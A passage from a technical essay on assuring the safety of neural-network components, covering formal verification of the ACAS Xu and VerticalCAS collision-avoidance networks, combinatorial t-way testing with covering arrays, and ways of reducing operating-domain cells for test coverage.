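The developers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can produce anything from 0 to 1, so the simplest calculation gives an upper limit of 2 and the proof fails. This limit is too loose because no value of x makes both units reach 1 at once. The verifier can split the box at zero. The first unit produces 0 when x is between −1 and 0, and the second produces 0 when x is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1 in each half. The two halves cover the whole box, so the property holds.

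A better calculation avoids the split. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to exactly 1, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. Many of the fastest verifiers use linear bounds like these and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with splitting. Dividing each of n inputs into four ranges produces 4ⁿ boxes. A verifier can also split on the units, treating "this unit produces zero" and "this unit passes its value on" as separate cases. This gives up to 2ʳ cases for r units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) show in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, postpones splitting for as long as possible. They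 found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the limits to settle the rest.

### Collision avoidance networks, from days to seconds

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its developers had considered replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with neural networks of less than 3 megabytes. An earlier certification approach used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had passed every one and the sample had matched real use, the statistical bound on the average failure rate would be about 2 in a million. Katz and colleagues do not think such testing can prove that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

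The system has seven state variables. Its designers divided two of them, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, into discrete values and trained one network for each combination, giving 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. The five remaining inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Each proof therefore covers only five dimensions, but a property that should hold for the whole system needs 45 proofs.

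Reluplex checked ten properties. One requires that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (a lower score means a better action). Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in a total of 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days, and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on a property that forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Katz and colleagues attribute this to the large input region and the particular network.

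Later verifiers were much faster. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced Neurify, which checked one of the ten properties in 21 seconds, compared with more than six hours for Reluplex. Neurify improved on ReluVal, the verifier from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), by using linear formulas to tighten its limits. But ReluVal always timed out on a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixel values once each pixel could vary by 5 or more. Even with only five inputs, a wide region could still take a lot of computation. The exact method in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) did not outperform ReluVal on the distant-aircraft property because the large input range contained so many pieces on which the network is linear.

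Verifying the same networks is now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of 13 verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 instances, each pairing one network with one property. Three verifiers solved every instance within the limit of 116 seconds each, and many instances took only a few seconds. They proved the property in 139 instances and found a counterexample in the other 47. The hardware differed from that used in 2017, so better methods account for only part of the gain.

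### Whole domains and small neighbourhoods

The ten ACAS Xu properties apply only to parts of the input space, such as encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving all ten would not show that the system's advice is right everywhere, because nobody has written a property that defines the right advice for every encounter.

Some of the other tasks in the competition do cover an entire domain. In one, called cersyve, the networks include a safety certificate for a control system, which is a function that identifies states from which the system will stay safe. The verifier has to show that the certificate is correct for every state within fixed bounds. The 12 instances have two to six state variables, and three verifiers solved all of them, half by finding a counterexample. A proof of this kind is close to what a safety case needs for a component's domain because it leaves no untested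 points between cells. The safety case must still justify the bounds and the model of how the system moves.

For images, verifiers usually try to prove only that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel value in one image can vary slightly. The table shows the best result by any one verifier, where "solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Task | Inputs | Region for each instance | Solved |
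|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Part of the state space | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates | 2 to 6 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | Close to one image | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | Close to one image | 178 of 200 |
| Images, networks trained to be provable | 3,072 or more | Close to one image | 38 of 60 |

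Verifiers can do better on an average image than the image results suggest, because the organisers of these tasks removed many easy instances or deliberately included hard ones. But even solving all the instances would not establish safety over an operating domain, because each result covers only variations of one image, as with the fog proofs for the stop-sign detector.

Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks trained specifically to make proofs easier, in which a wider neighbourhood reduced both accuracy on ordinary images and the proportion of answers that could be proved. One network for small photographs classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer for 66.0% when each pixel value varied by up to 2/255 of its full range. For a network of the same design trained for variations of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and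 35.5%.

Another task varies a physical parameter, the position or angle of an indoor camera, instead of changing pixels independently. The best verifiers solved 99 of 100 instances, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. With ranges that small, covering one metre of movement in a single scene would take 50,000 proofs. Covering every combination of position and angle across one metre and ten degrees would take a billion.

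Developers can sometimes make an image problem low-dimensional by placing an image generator in front of the component. In one task, the generator takes four variables that control the surroundings and a fifth that sets the distance to a vehicle, and a second network estimates the distance from the generated image. The best verifiers solved 20 of 21 instances, again over small ranges. The verifier works with five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. As with synthetic rain, the safety case must also show that these images are realistic.

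### Trusting the verifier

A reviewer who accepts a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. Reluplex uses approximate arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its results are therefore not fully guaranteed. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex produce false counterexamples for two safe networks.

Verifiers still produce wrong results. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed verifier had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner had one. On a task with a vision transformer network, one verifier reported proving all 200 instances, while the next best proved 123. This might be a real advance or a fault in the program, and the results don't show which, because the task's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples.

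A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can expose by running the network on that input. Ladner and colleagues set a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to produce proofs of the properties they report as verified. If a separate, simpler program could check these proofs, the reviewer would have to take less on trust.

### Where the number of parameters misleads

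The count kⁿ gives every parameter and every cell the same weight. Suppose six of the ten parameters in the running example have no effect on the component's failures. The 1,048,576 cells then form 256 groups of 4,096, and the cells in each group have the same failure rate. Developers can pool the tests within each group, so they need 766,720 tests instead of 3.1 billion.

To leave out the six parameters, they have to show that these have no effect. Testing every combination would take as much work as keeping the parameters in. Sometimes the design shows that a parameter has no effect, for example when a controller receives no signal that depends on cabin lighting. In other cases the evidence is less certain, as with air temperature in the flight envelope.

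During the proof, a verifier can discover that it does not need to split the range of some inputs, because the limits on the output are already tight enough across the full range. The cost then depends more on the number of inputs that matter to the property than on the total number of inputs. But this works only for inputs that the network receives, and it cannot reveal a condition missing from the list of parameters.

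Some parts of the domain also need narrower cells than others. In the continuity example with L = 2, suppose the output at the centre of the domain is 1 away from the safety limit instead of 0.5. No point is more than 0.5 from the centre in any parameter, so the output can't cross the limit anywhere, and one test would cover all 1,048,576 cells. Near the limit, the margin is smaller, so the cells must be much narrower. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower ranges where a parameter has more influence on safety, although their own case study uses equal widths.

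The number of inputs alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The ACAS Xu networks all have five inputs and equal numbers of units. Reluplex needed about 11 minutes per network to prove that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead, but it took 50 hours on a single network for another property. In the 2026 competition, a verifier called PyRAT solved 97% of the instances in a malware detection task with about 4,000 inputs, but only 10% in a task about the stability of a controller with six inputs.

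For a safety case, the count is therefore most useful as a warning about evidence that treats every cell separately. With ten parameters and the failure rates in the example, such evidence requires too many tests to be practical, but this does not mean the domain is too complex. If failures depend on only two or three parameters at a time, developers can test the relevant combinations with far fewer than a million tests.

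## What interactions between parameters add

In work on operating domains, "interaction" can mean either a dependence between parameters or their joint effect on the component's errors. Dependence makes some parameter values occur together or prevents them from doing so. Heavy rain, for example, does not fall from a clear sky. Dependence can therefore reduce the number of cells in the domain. A joint effect occurs when, for example, a low sun dazzles a camera only if the road is wet and reflects the light. Developers have to test parameters together to find such effects. Using "interaction" only for joint effects is clearer.

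### Dependence and joint effects

Suppose developers divide rain into none, light, moderate and heavy, and cloud into clear, scattered, broken and overcast. Three of the 16 combinations, those with rain under a clear sky, cannot occur. If rain and cloud are two of ten parameters with four ranges each, this relation reduces the number of cells from 1,048,576 to 851,968. Stefani and colleagues distinguish statistical tendencies from relations that follow from physical laws. Fog may be rare in strong wind, but developers who must cover every cell still have to include foggy, windy conditions.

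Joint effects concern the component instead. In this invented example, a detector misses stop signs at the following rates:

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| High sun | 1% | 1% |
| Low sun | 1% | 20% |

Developers who start with a high sun and a dry road see no change in the component's performance if they only lower the sun or only wet the road, but performance gets worse when they do both.

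Sun angle and wetness could have this joint effect even if they occurred independently. Rain and cloud, however, depend on each other even if cloud never affects the detector. Ordinary driving data can obscure this difference. If a fleet collects its images in a British winter, when the sun is low and roads are often wet, its developers may blame the low sun alone. Testing in low sun on dry roads would reveal the mistake.

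A simulation of automated valet parking gives a less clear example. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses decision trees to derive the boundaries of the operating domain from simulation records. Each resulting rule combines three to five conditions, and the rules restrict speed only when the sun angle is above a certain value. This suggests a joint effect but does not measure one, because a decision tree can produce such rules even when each parameter acts separately.

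### Separate effects add up

Take ten parameters with four ranges each. In the simplest case, each parameter adds its own amount to the failure rate, whatever the values of the others:

failure rate = baseline + effect of parameter 1 + … + effect of parameter 10

Developers can choose one cell as the baseline and change one parameter at a time. Each of the ten parameters has three other ranges, so this takes 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 cells. The failure rates in those cells determine the rates in all the others.

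To show with 95% confidence that no cell has a failure rate of 0.001 or more, the developers need about 3.1 billion tests if they gather separate evidence for each cell. If the effects add, they need 2,996 failure-free tests in each of the 31 cells, or 92,876 in total. This is enough because any cell with a failure rate of 0.001 differs from the baseline in at most ten parameters, and the failure rates in the cells with only one of those changes must add up to at least 0.001. The chance that all of those cells pass is therefore at most 5%. At one test per second, the testing takes 26 hours instead of 100 years.

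In the opposite case, the failure rate in one cell has no relation to the rate in any other. The component might fail at one combination of all ten values and nowhere else, and tests in the other 1,048,575 cells would not reveal it. The developers therefore need all 3.1 billion tests.

Between these extremes, the amount of evidence depends on how many parameters act together. If only pairs interact, 436 numbers determine the failure rate in every cell: the baseline, 30 separate effects, and nine joint effects for each of the 45 pairs. If triples also interact, the total is 3,676.

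Whether two parameters interact also depends on the rule for combining their separate effects. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of clear frames, 3% of rainy ones and 3% of foggy ones. Adding the two increases of 2 percentage points to the clear-frame rate predicts 5% in rain and fog together, but tripling that rate once for rain and again for fog predicts 9%. If the developers measure 9%, the parameters interact under the additive rule but not under the multiplicative one.

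Whether the effects of parameters add or multiply matters most when many conditions are bad at once. If the baseline is one failure in a million and each of ten parameters can triple it on its own, the predicted rate in the worst cell is 21 failures in a million if the effects add and about 59,000 if they multiply. A safety case that relies on changing one parameter at a time therefore also needs tests in cells where many parameters are bad together.

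### Testing every pair or triple

If failures depend on only a few parameters at a time, developers can use t-way testing. As Lei, Kacker and colleagues define it in *IPOG*, this requires at least one test for every combination of values of any t parameters. A table of tests that meets the requirement is a covering array. This one covers all pairs for three on/off parameters:

| Test | A | B | C |
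|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain all four pairs (00, 01, 10 and 11), so four tests are enough instead of eight.

The saving is larger with more parameters, because each test covers many combinations at once. There are 45 ways to choose two parameters out of ten, and with four values each, every choice has 16 pairs of values. That makes 720 pairs to cover, and each test covers 45 of them. The same calculation for larger t gives:

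| Parameters taken together (t) | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Tests if none overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 210 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

Some overlap is usually unavoidable. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 21 as the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of values across seven four-valued parameters, so ten such parameters need at least 21.

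A simple construction achieves it with 28 tests. Sixteen tests can cover all pairs of values among five parameters. The developers then make the other five parameters copies of these, so the sixth always has the same value as the first, the seventh the same as the second, and so on. The only pairs still missing are those where a parameter and its copy have different values. Twelve more tests cover these, one for each way of giving the first five parameters one value and the other five a different value.

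Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that, for larger t, the real number of tests may be up to two or three times the number without overlap. Covering all triples in the example would then take up to 128 to 192 tests.

Lei and colleagues build an array one parameter at a time. Their algorithm starts with every combination of values for the first t parameters. For each further parameter, it adds a value to every existing test, choosing the one that covers the most missing combinations, and then adds tests for any combinations still missing. For fixed t, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

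The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes tables of array sizes. These sizes are upper limits because someone may find a smaller array. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* (2008) gives sizes for arrays that cover every combination of values for any four parameters, when each parameter has six values. Ten parameters need 3,713 tests and 140 need 13,390, so 14 times as many parameters need less than four times as many tests.

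Dependence between parameters makes arrays harder to construct. If rain cannot fall from a clear sky, three of the 720 pairs are impossible and need no test. But any test that contains one of those pairs cannot be run, so other tests must cover its remaining pairs.

### How many conditions trigger a failure in conventional software

The case for a small t comes mainly from records of past failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed error reports from a NASA system and compared them with earlier studies, counting the conditions that each failure required. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, for example, the count is two.

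| System | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | Testing all pairs could detect 97% of the flaws; the most complex failure needed four conditions |
| Early versions of the Mozilla browser and Apache web server | Bug reports | More than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions; none needed more than six |
| NASA system for managing scientific data | 329 error reports from development | 67% of failures needed one condition, 93% at most two, 98% at most three |
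| Planning software on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft | Tests of all pairs of input values | The tests found over 80% of two kinds of planning flaw, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs |

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing all pairs of values would have found this failure.

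The NASA percentages come from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), which warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more, and is insufficient for mission-critical software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest a t of four to six, depending on how dependable the software must be.

These records probably understate how often failures need many conditions. The medical study began with 342 recalls, but only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions is hard to reproduce, so it is more likely to be among the other 233, or to have no report at all. Some of the browser and server bug reports did not make clear which conditions were necessary, so the researchers counted conservatively and may instead have overstated the highest numbers.

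NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, still reports that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors. It adds that even a test set covering all combinations of up to six factors is not guaranteed to find every defect.

None of the systems in the table learned its behaviour from data, and the pattern might not hold for systems that did. In ordinary software, faulty code often runs only when a few nested conditions are met. In an example from *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, the faulty line runs only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. The units of a neural network instead add up many weighted inputs, and nothing in this design limits a failure to two or three conditions.

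### Measuring the coverage of collected data

Developers of learned components often have images before they have a test plan. They can measure which combinations of parameter values the images already contain, as NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* does for existing test sets. For pairs, they take two parameters, ignore the others, and check which combinations of the two parameters' values occur in the images. They repeat this for every two parameters and calculate the share of the 720 value pairs that occur.

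Projection coverage is based on the same idea, where a "projection" includes only some of the parameters. Cheng and colleagues proposed a version for learned components. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) reports that they divide the input space by weighted criteria that describe the operating conditions, and combine this with methods from conventional combinatorial testing.

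The measure can reveal gaps even in a data set with many images. Suppose a data set contains 100,000 frames from 30 drives, and the ten listed conditions stay constant during each drive. For coverage, the frames count as only 30 tests. They could in principle cover every pair, but at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 of the 7,680 triples. More than half of the triples would be missing, and more frames from the same drives would not add any. The developers can use the list of missing combinations to plan further drives.

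### Whether t-way coverage suffices

Suppose a component passes every test in a t-way covering array, and its developers conclude that it has no failures anywhere in its domain. Their conclusion follows if all four of these premises are true:

1. The parameter list contains every condition that affects failures.
2. No failure needs more than t of these conditions.
3. If the component fails anywhere in a combination of t ranges, it fails everywhere in that combination.
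4. One test in the combination is enough to reveal the failure.

An incomplete list is as harmful here as it was in the flight envelope, where the developers had left out air temperature. Developers can partly remedy this by repeating the array in different places and seasons, so that unlisted conditions vary too. If the same combination causes far more failures in July than in March, an unlisted condition probably matters. But this cannot reveal a condition that stays the same in all the repetitions.

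The evidence for a limit on t is weakest for learned components. For example, a detector might fail once the image has lost 25 points of contrast, and ten conditions, such as fog, dusk and a dirty lens, might each remove 0, 1, 2 or 3 points. Eight conditions at their worst remove only 24 points, so every failure needs at least nine. The detector fails in 2,893 of the 1,048,576 cells. A random set of 28 cells has about a 7% chance of including a failure, and even an array that covers every combination of values for any eight parameters could miss them all.

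Developers could find this problem by measuring contrast instead of recording only pass or fail. The losses of contrast add up, even though the failures involve nine conditions. By changing one condition at a time, developers learn that each can remove 3 points, so they can predict a loss of 30 points in the worst cell, and therefore a failure, without testing that cell. For a real detector, they might record its confidence score or the distance at which it first finds a sign. They would have to check in other cells that the effects on this measurement add up and that the measurement predicts failures.

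Developers can also justify the limit on t by using experience with similar systems. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that if a type of application has never needed more than four conditions to reveal a failure, developers might test all combinations of five. This could work for a family of sign detectors with a long record of carefully analysed failures. But a retrained network may fail in different ways from its predecessor, so it is less clear that its developers can rely on the old record.

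The assumption that a failure occurs throughout its combination of ranges also comes from conventional testing. Testers divide a continuous parameter into ranges and assume that if the software works for one value in a range, it works for the others. Kuhn and colleagues consider this often reasonable if the testers choose the ranges well. If the code contains a condition such as "if speed exceeds 60", then 60 is an obvious place to divide the speed values, but a learned component gives testers no such condition to work from.

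Before the valet parking simulation, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divided speed into low, medium and high, with medium running from 31 to 60 km/h. The rules they later derived from the simulation records had speed boundaries at 43.79 and 56.64 km/h, both inside the medium range. The new boundaries for lighting, fog and rain also fell inside existing ranges. A single test at medium speed could therefore have missed a point where conditions moved into or out of the domain.

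The exact boundaries deserve little weight, because for some conditions above 56.64 km/h one of the published rules places the system inside the domain and another places it outside. The general remedy is still sound. Developers can start with wide ranges and divide them wherever test results change, but they may miss a small failing region, because this method finds a boundary only if the first tests fall on both sides of it.

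The remaining assumption is that one test is enough. The detector in the example misses only 20% of signs in low sun on a wet road, so a single test would probably not reveal the problem. With 14 independent tests, the chance that none reveals it drops to about 4%. The developers could therefore repeat the 28-test array 14 times with different images, for 392 tests in total.

Even when a test triggers an error, the developers may not see it. Stefani and colleagues cite a model by Voas in which a test reveals a fault only if the test runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches an observable output. If a detector misses a stop sign in one frame but a later component fills the gap, the car still stops. Testers who watch only the car will record a success, so they should also record the detector's output.

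Wiesbrock objects more broadly that combinatorial test results are not valid for judging how often a learned component is wrong without statistical information about where the component will operate. The frequency of errors matters because a learned component will always give some wrong answers, so a single one does not show that it is defective.

Repeated tests can at least give a failure rate for each pair of values, and the covering approach still saves work because each test counts towards 45 pairs. If every pair occurs equally often, about 48,000 tests give 2,995 tests for each of the 720 pairs. If none fails, the developers have 95% confidence, for each pair separately, that its average failure rate is below 0.001. But each pair includes 65,536 cells, one for every combination of the other eight parameters' values. The component could fail every time in one of those cells and still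 have an average failure rate of about 0.000015 for the pair.

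## Removing combinations that cannot occur or cannot cause harm

Covering arrays save work only when failures depend on a few parameters at a time. Developers who cannot show this have to go back to covering whole cells, but they may be able to leave many out. Some cells describe conditions that never occur, and in others nothing the component does can cause harm. Stefani and colleagues built a procedure for removing such cells in aviation, where regulators want evidence that tests cover the whole domain. They tried it on VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance system that advises pilots whether to climb or descend and whose domain has 55,296,000 cells.

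### The procedure

1. **Group parameters.** Developers merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation. Because a merged parameter can hide a difference that matters, they should split it again temporarily and check that no new dangerous behaviour appears.
2. **Classify the dependences.** Deterministic dependences follow from physical laws. Developers have to estimate statistical ones from data, where a relation may be a coincidence and not a cause.
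3. **Turn them into constraints.** A deterministic dependence gives a rule that deletes impossible cells. A statistical one can only mark cells as improbable, and developers may delete those only if the certification authority agrees. They can also delete cells that are possible but harmless. When in doubt, they keep the cell.
4. **Divide the ranges.** Parameters with more influence on safety get narrower ranges. This works for quantities that have an order. Pure categories need separate treatment.
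5. **List the uncovered cells.** Developers compare the remaining cells with the tests they have run, turn each gap into a new scenario, and repeat until no gap is left.

Grouping comes first because it changes which parameters exist. Developers divide the domain into ranges late so that they only have to divide the part they still need.

### From 55 million cells to 76,416

VerticalCAS has too few variables to need grouping. Stefani and colleagues instead made their largest cut by fixing two of the five.

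| Variable | Range | Ranges at first | Ranges after fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude relative to the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible advisories | 9 | 1 |
| Cells | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

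The previous advisory was held constant because it records what the system advised a moment earlier, not where the aircraft are. The intruder's vertical rate was held constant because the intruder flew level in all the simulations.

Two constraints then reduced the 192,000 cells further. One limits the altitude difference. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet of each other vertically. The intruder stays level and the own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so in t seconds the gap can shrink by at most 3200t/60 feet. The largest gap that can still end in a conflict at closest approach is therefore

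h_max(t) = min(1500, 100 + 3200t/60) feet

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, and the researchers drop every cell above it. The limit reaches the edge of the domain when 3200t/60 = 1,400, at about 26 seconds. With more time left than that, they keep every altitude.

The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, with the own aircraft either below the intruder and descending or above it and climbing. After both constraints, 76,416 cells remain.

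Stefani and colleagues do not report how many cells each constraint removes, but checking the constraints at each cell's midpoint reproduces their total exactly. By this method, the altitude bound removes 39,168 cells, leaving 152,832, and the rule about diverging aircraft removes half of those.

### Why coverage fell

The 1.97 million states recorded in earlier simulations covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 cells left after the constraints (2.62%).

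Coverage fell because the deleted cells had slightly higher coverage than the rest, at 3.85%. This is probably because the simulations recorded many diverging states, which the constraint deletes. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the own aircraft began its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before closest approach, and a successful manoeuvre makes the aircraft diverge.

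The coverage percentage is a poor measure of the remaining work, which fell from 185,545 uncovered cells to 74,415. It could also overstate progress, because developers can raise it without running any tests by deleting cells they have not tested.

Measuring coverage one parameter at a time can mislead even more. In the later paper, which used somewhat different ranges, the recordings covered 90% of the altitude ranges, 64% of the ranges for the aircraft's own vertical rate and all of the time ranges. Each of these figures can be high even if the recordings contain few combinations of the three parameters.

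### Whether the constraints discard dangerous encounters

Stefani and colleagues claim that their reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination. The altitude bound nearly justifies this claim, but if they judged cells by their midpoints, they removed some safety-relevant cells at the edge. For example, the cell from 120 to 150 feet in the last second has its midpoint above the bound, but an aircraft 125 feet away with 0.9 seconds left could still come within 100 feet. Keeping every cell that contains such a state would add about 1,100 cells, which is a manageable number.

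The bound also covers only conflicts at closest approach. Julian and Kochenderfer, who published VerticalCAS, point out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) that the two aircraft may then be flying in the same direction at the same speed, and so must stay apart vertically for as long as they fly together. An aircraft 500 feet above the intruder at closest approach is outside the bound but could descend into the intruder ten seconds later.

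A more basic fault of the rule about diverging aircraft is that it deletes cells in which the aircraft will have a near mid-air collision even if neither changes course. Suppose the own aircraft is 15 feet below the intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute, with 10 seconds left until closest approach. The gap is growing, but it will be only 32 feet at closest approach, which counts as a near mid-air collision. If each cell is represented by its midpoint, 474 of the deleted cells end this way when both aircraft hold their vertical rates.

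Many more combinations become dangerous if the own aircraft can reverse its vertical direction. For example, an aircraft might be 300 feet below the intruder and descending at 500 feet per minute, 15 seconds before the two pass. If it keeps descending, it will pass 425 feet below. But suppose VerticalCAS wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot accelerates upwards at 8.33 feet per second squared, the gentlest response Julian and Kochenderfer assume for this advisory. The aircraft levels off after one second, reaches the advised rate three seconds later, and passes 8 feet above the intruder.

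An encounter that is diverging now is safe only if the system does not turn it into a converging one. A wrong advisory could do that, and the tests are meant to find such advisories. Removing the encounter from the tests therefore assumes that the component behaves correctly in untested conditions. The two constraints also contradict each other. The altitude bound allows for the own aircraft closing the gap at full speed, whatever it is doing now, while the rule about diverging aircraft assumes that it will keep its current direction.

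Reversals occur in simulations of this system. Julian and Kochenderfer analysed what happens when the pilot may respond up to three seconds late. The system advises a descent while the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The aircraft then passes through the intruder's altitude, and the system reverses its advice. Repeated reversals made near mid-air collisions possible. They removed this possibility by preventing the system from reversing more than once.

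A sounder rule would keep the altitude bound and subtract the ground that an aircraft loses while reversing. An aircraft moving away at r feet per second needs (r + 53.3)/a seconds to reach the full closing speed of 53.3 feet per second, where a is its acceleration. By then it has fallen (r + 53.3)²/2a feet behind an aircraft that was closing at full speed from the start. Once there is time for a full reversal, the largest dangerous gap is

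100 + 53.3t − (r + 53.3)²/2a feet

Julian and Kochenderfer assume a limit of a = 10.7 when no advisory is active. With that limit, the aircraft descending at 500 feet per minute loses 178 feet. With 15 seconds left, it could reach an intruder up to 722 feet above. Applying this rule to the whole domain would put back nearly nine in ten of the diverging cells. About 144,000 of the 192,000 cells would remain, so the constraints would reduce the work by a quarter instead of 60%. The reduction would be smaller still if the intruder could also manoeuvre.

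### The two fixed variables

The constraints account for only a small part of the reduction. Fixing the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate accounts for 99.8% of the cells removed. About 26 million cells would remain if both variables kept their full ranges and the same two constraints applied, with the closing speed doubled because both aircraft could then move.

The restriction to level intruders comes from the simulations. In the model that Julian and Kochenderfer used to design VerticalCAS, the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to an eighth of gravity, enough to go from level flight to 1,500 feet per minute in about six seconds. They also restricted their safety proof to level intruders, but they stated this as a condition of the result. A safety case that uses the 76,416 cells needs the same condition in its claim.

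Leaving out the previous advisory is harder to justify. VerticalCAS consists of nine neural networks, and the previous advisory determines which of them runs. If the version under test has the same design, a developer who left out the previous advisory could cover all 76,416 cells while running only one network. The previous advisory also affects how the encounter develops. It limits what the system may advise next (*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, 2019), and in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), the simulated pilot is still following it when the new advisory arrives. Including all nine values would increase the number of cells from 76,416 to 687,744.

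Whether developers need to remove these cells depends on what each test involves. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran newly trained versions of the nine networks on every point of a grid that included both the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate. The grid had 4,053,465 points per network, or about 36.5 million in total. They compared each answer with the large table of correct advisories that the networks are meant to compress, and stored the mismatches in a smaller table that overrides the network. One evaluation of the combined system took about 46 microseconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, evaluating each of the original 55,296,000 cells once would take 43 minutes.

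A fast component with a few numerical inputs and a table of correct answers can be checked over its full domain. Removing combinations matters when each test is a simulated flight with a pilot, two aircraft and a minute of motion. Those flights are still needed, because checking the networks alone cannot show the outcome of a sequence of advisories. The guarantee from that check also holds only at grid points, and during operation the system rounds every real state to the nearest one.

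### What a covered cell shows

A cell counts as covered once it contains one recorded state, regardless of what the system advised there. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient, and intend it to complement checks of the system's behaviour.

In the grid evaluation by Christensen and colleagues, the networks disagreed with the table at 2.23% of the points on average. If one test were run in each of the 76,416 cells and the same share disagreed, about 1,700 tests would produce a wrong advisory, even though coverage would be 100%.

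Stefani and colleagues suggest deliberately adding faults to the system and checking whether the tests in a cell reveal them. A test that passes both with and without the fault is weak evidence that the cell is free of such faults.

They acknowledge two further limits. First, cells with similar altitudes and speeds may produce very different activity inside the network, so spreading tests evenly over the domain need not exercise the network evenly. Second, the case study is small, with five variables, no grouping and no statistical dependences. It illustrates the procedure but doesn't establish that the procedure can handle dozens of parameters, because it leaves out most of the stages meant for large domains.

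### Micro-domains

Another approach is to divide the domain into small pieces and argue for each one separately. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, call these pieces micro-domains and tried the approach on a shunting locomotive in a simulated rail yard in Munich. The locomotive only had to drive from one track to another, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They split the route into four sections, each with a more complex track layout than the last.

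They also simplified the obstacles to cubes with edges from 0.5 to 3 metres, because no list of people, animals and lost cargo can be complete. They simulated each of eight variations of the route once with each of six cube sizes and once without a cube, for a total of 56 runs.

The tests found several faults. The locomotive sometimes stopped for objects on the neighbouring track because its digital map had only 27 points for 1.5 kilometres of route. It also detected cubes of up to almost 2 metres but missed larger ones. The detector was a conventional program that groups laser scanner readings into objects, and its default settings did not suit large objects. A tester who assumed that large obstacles are easier to detect might have tried only the smallest cube and removed the sizes that the detector missed from the tests.

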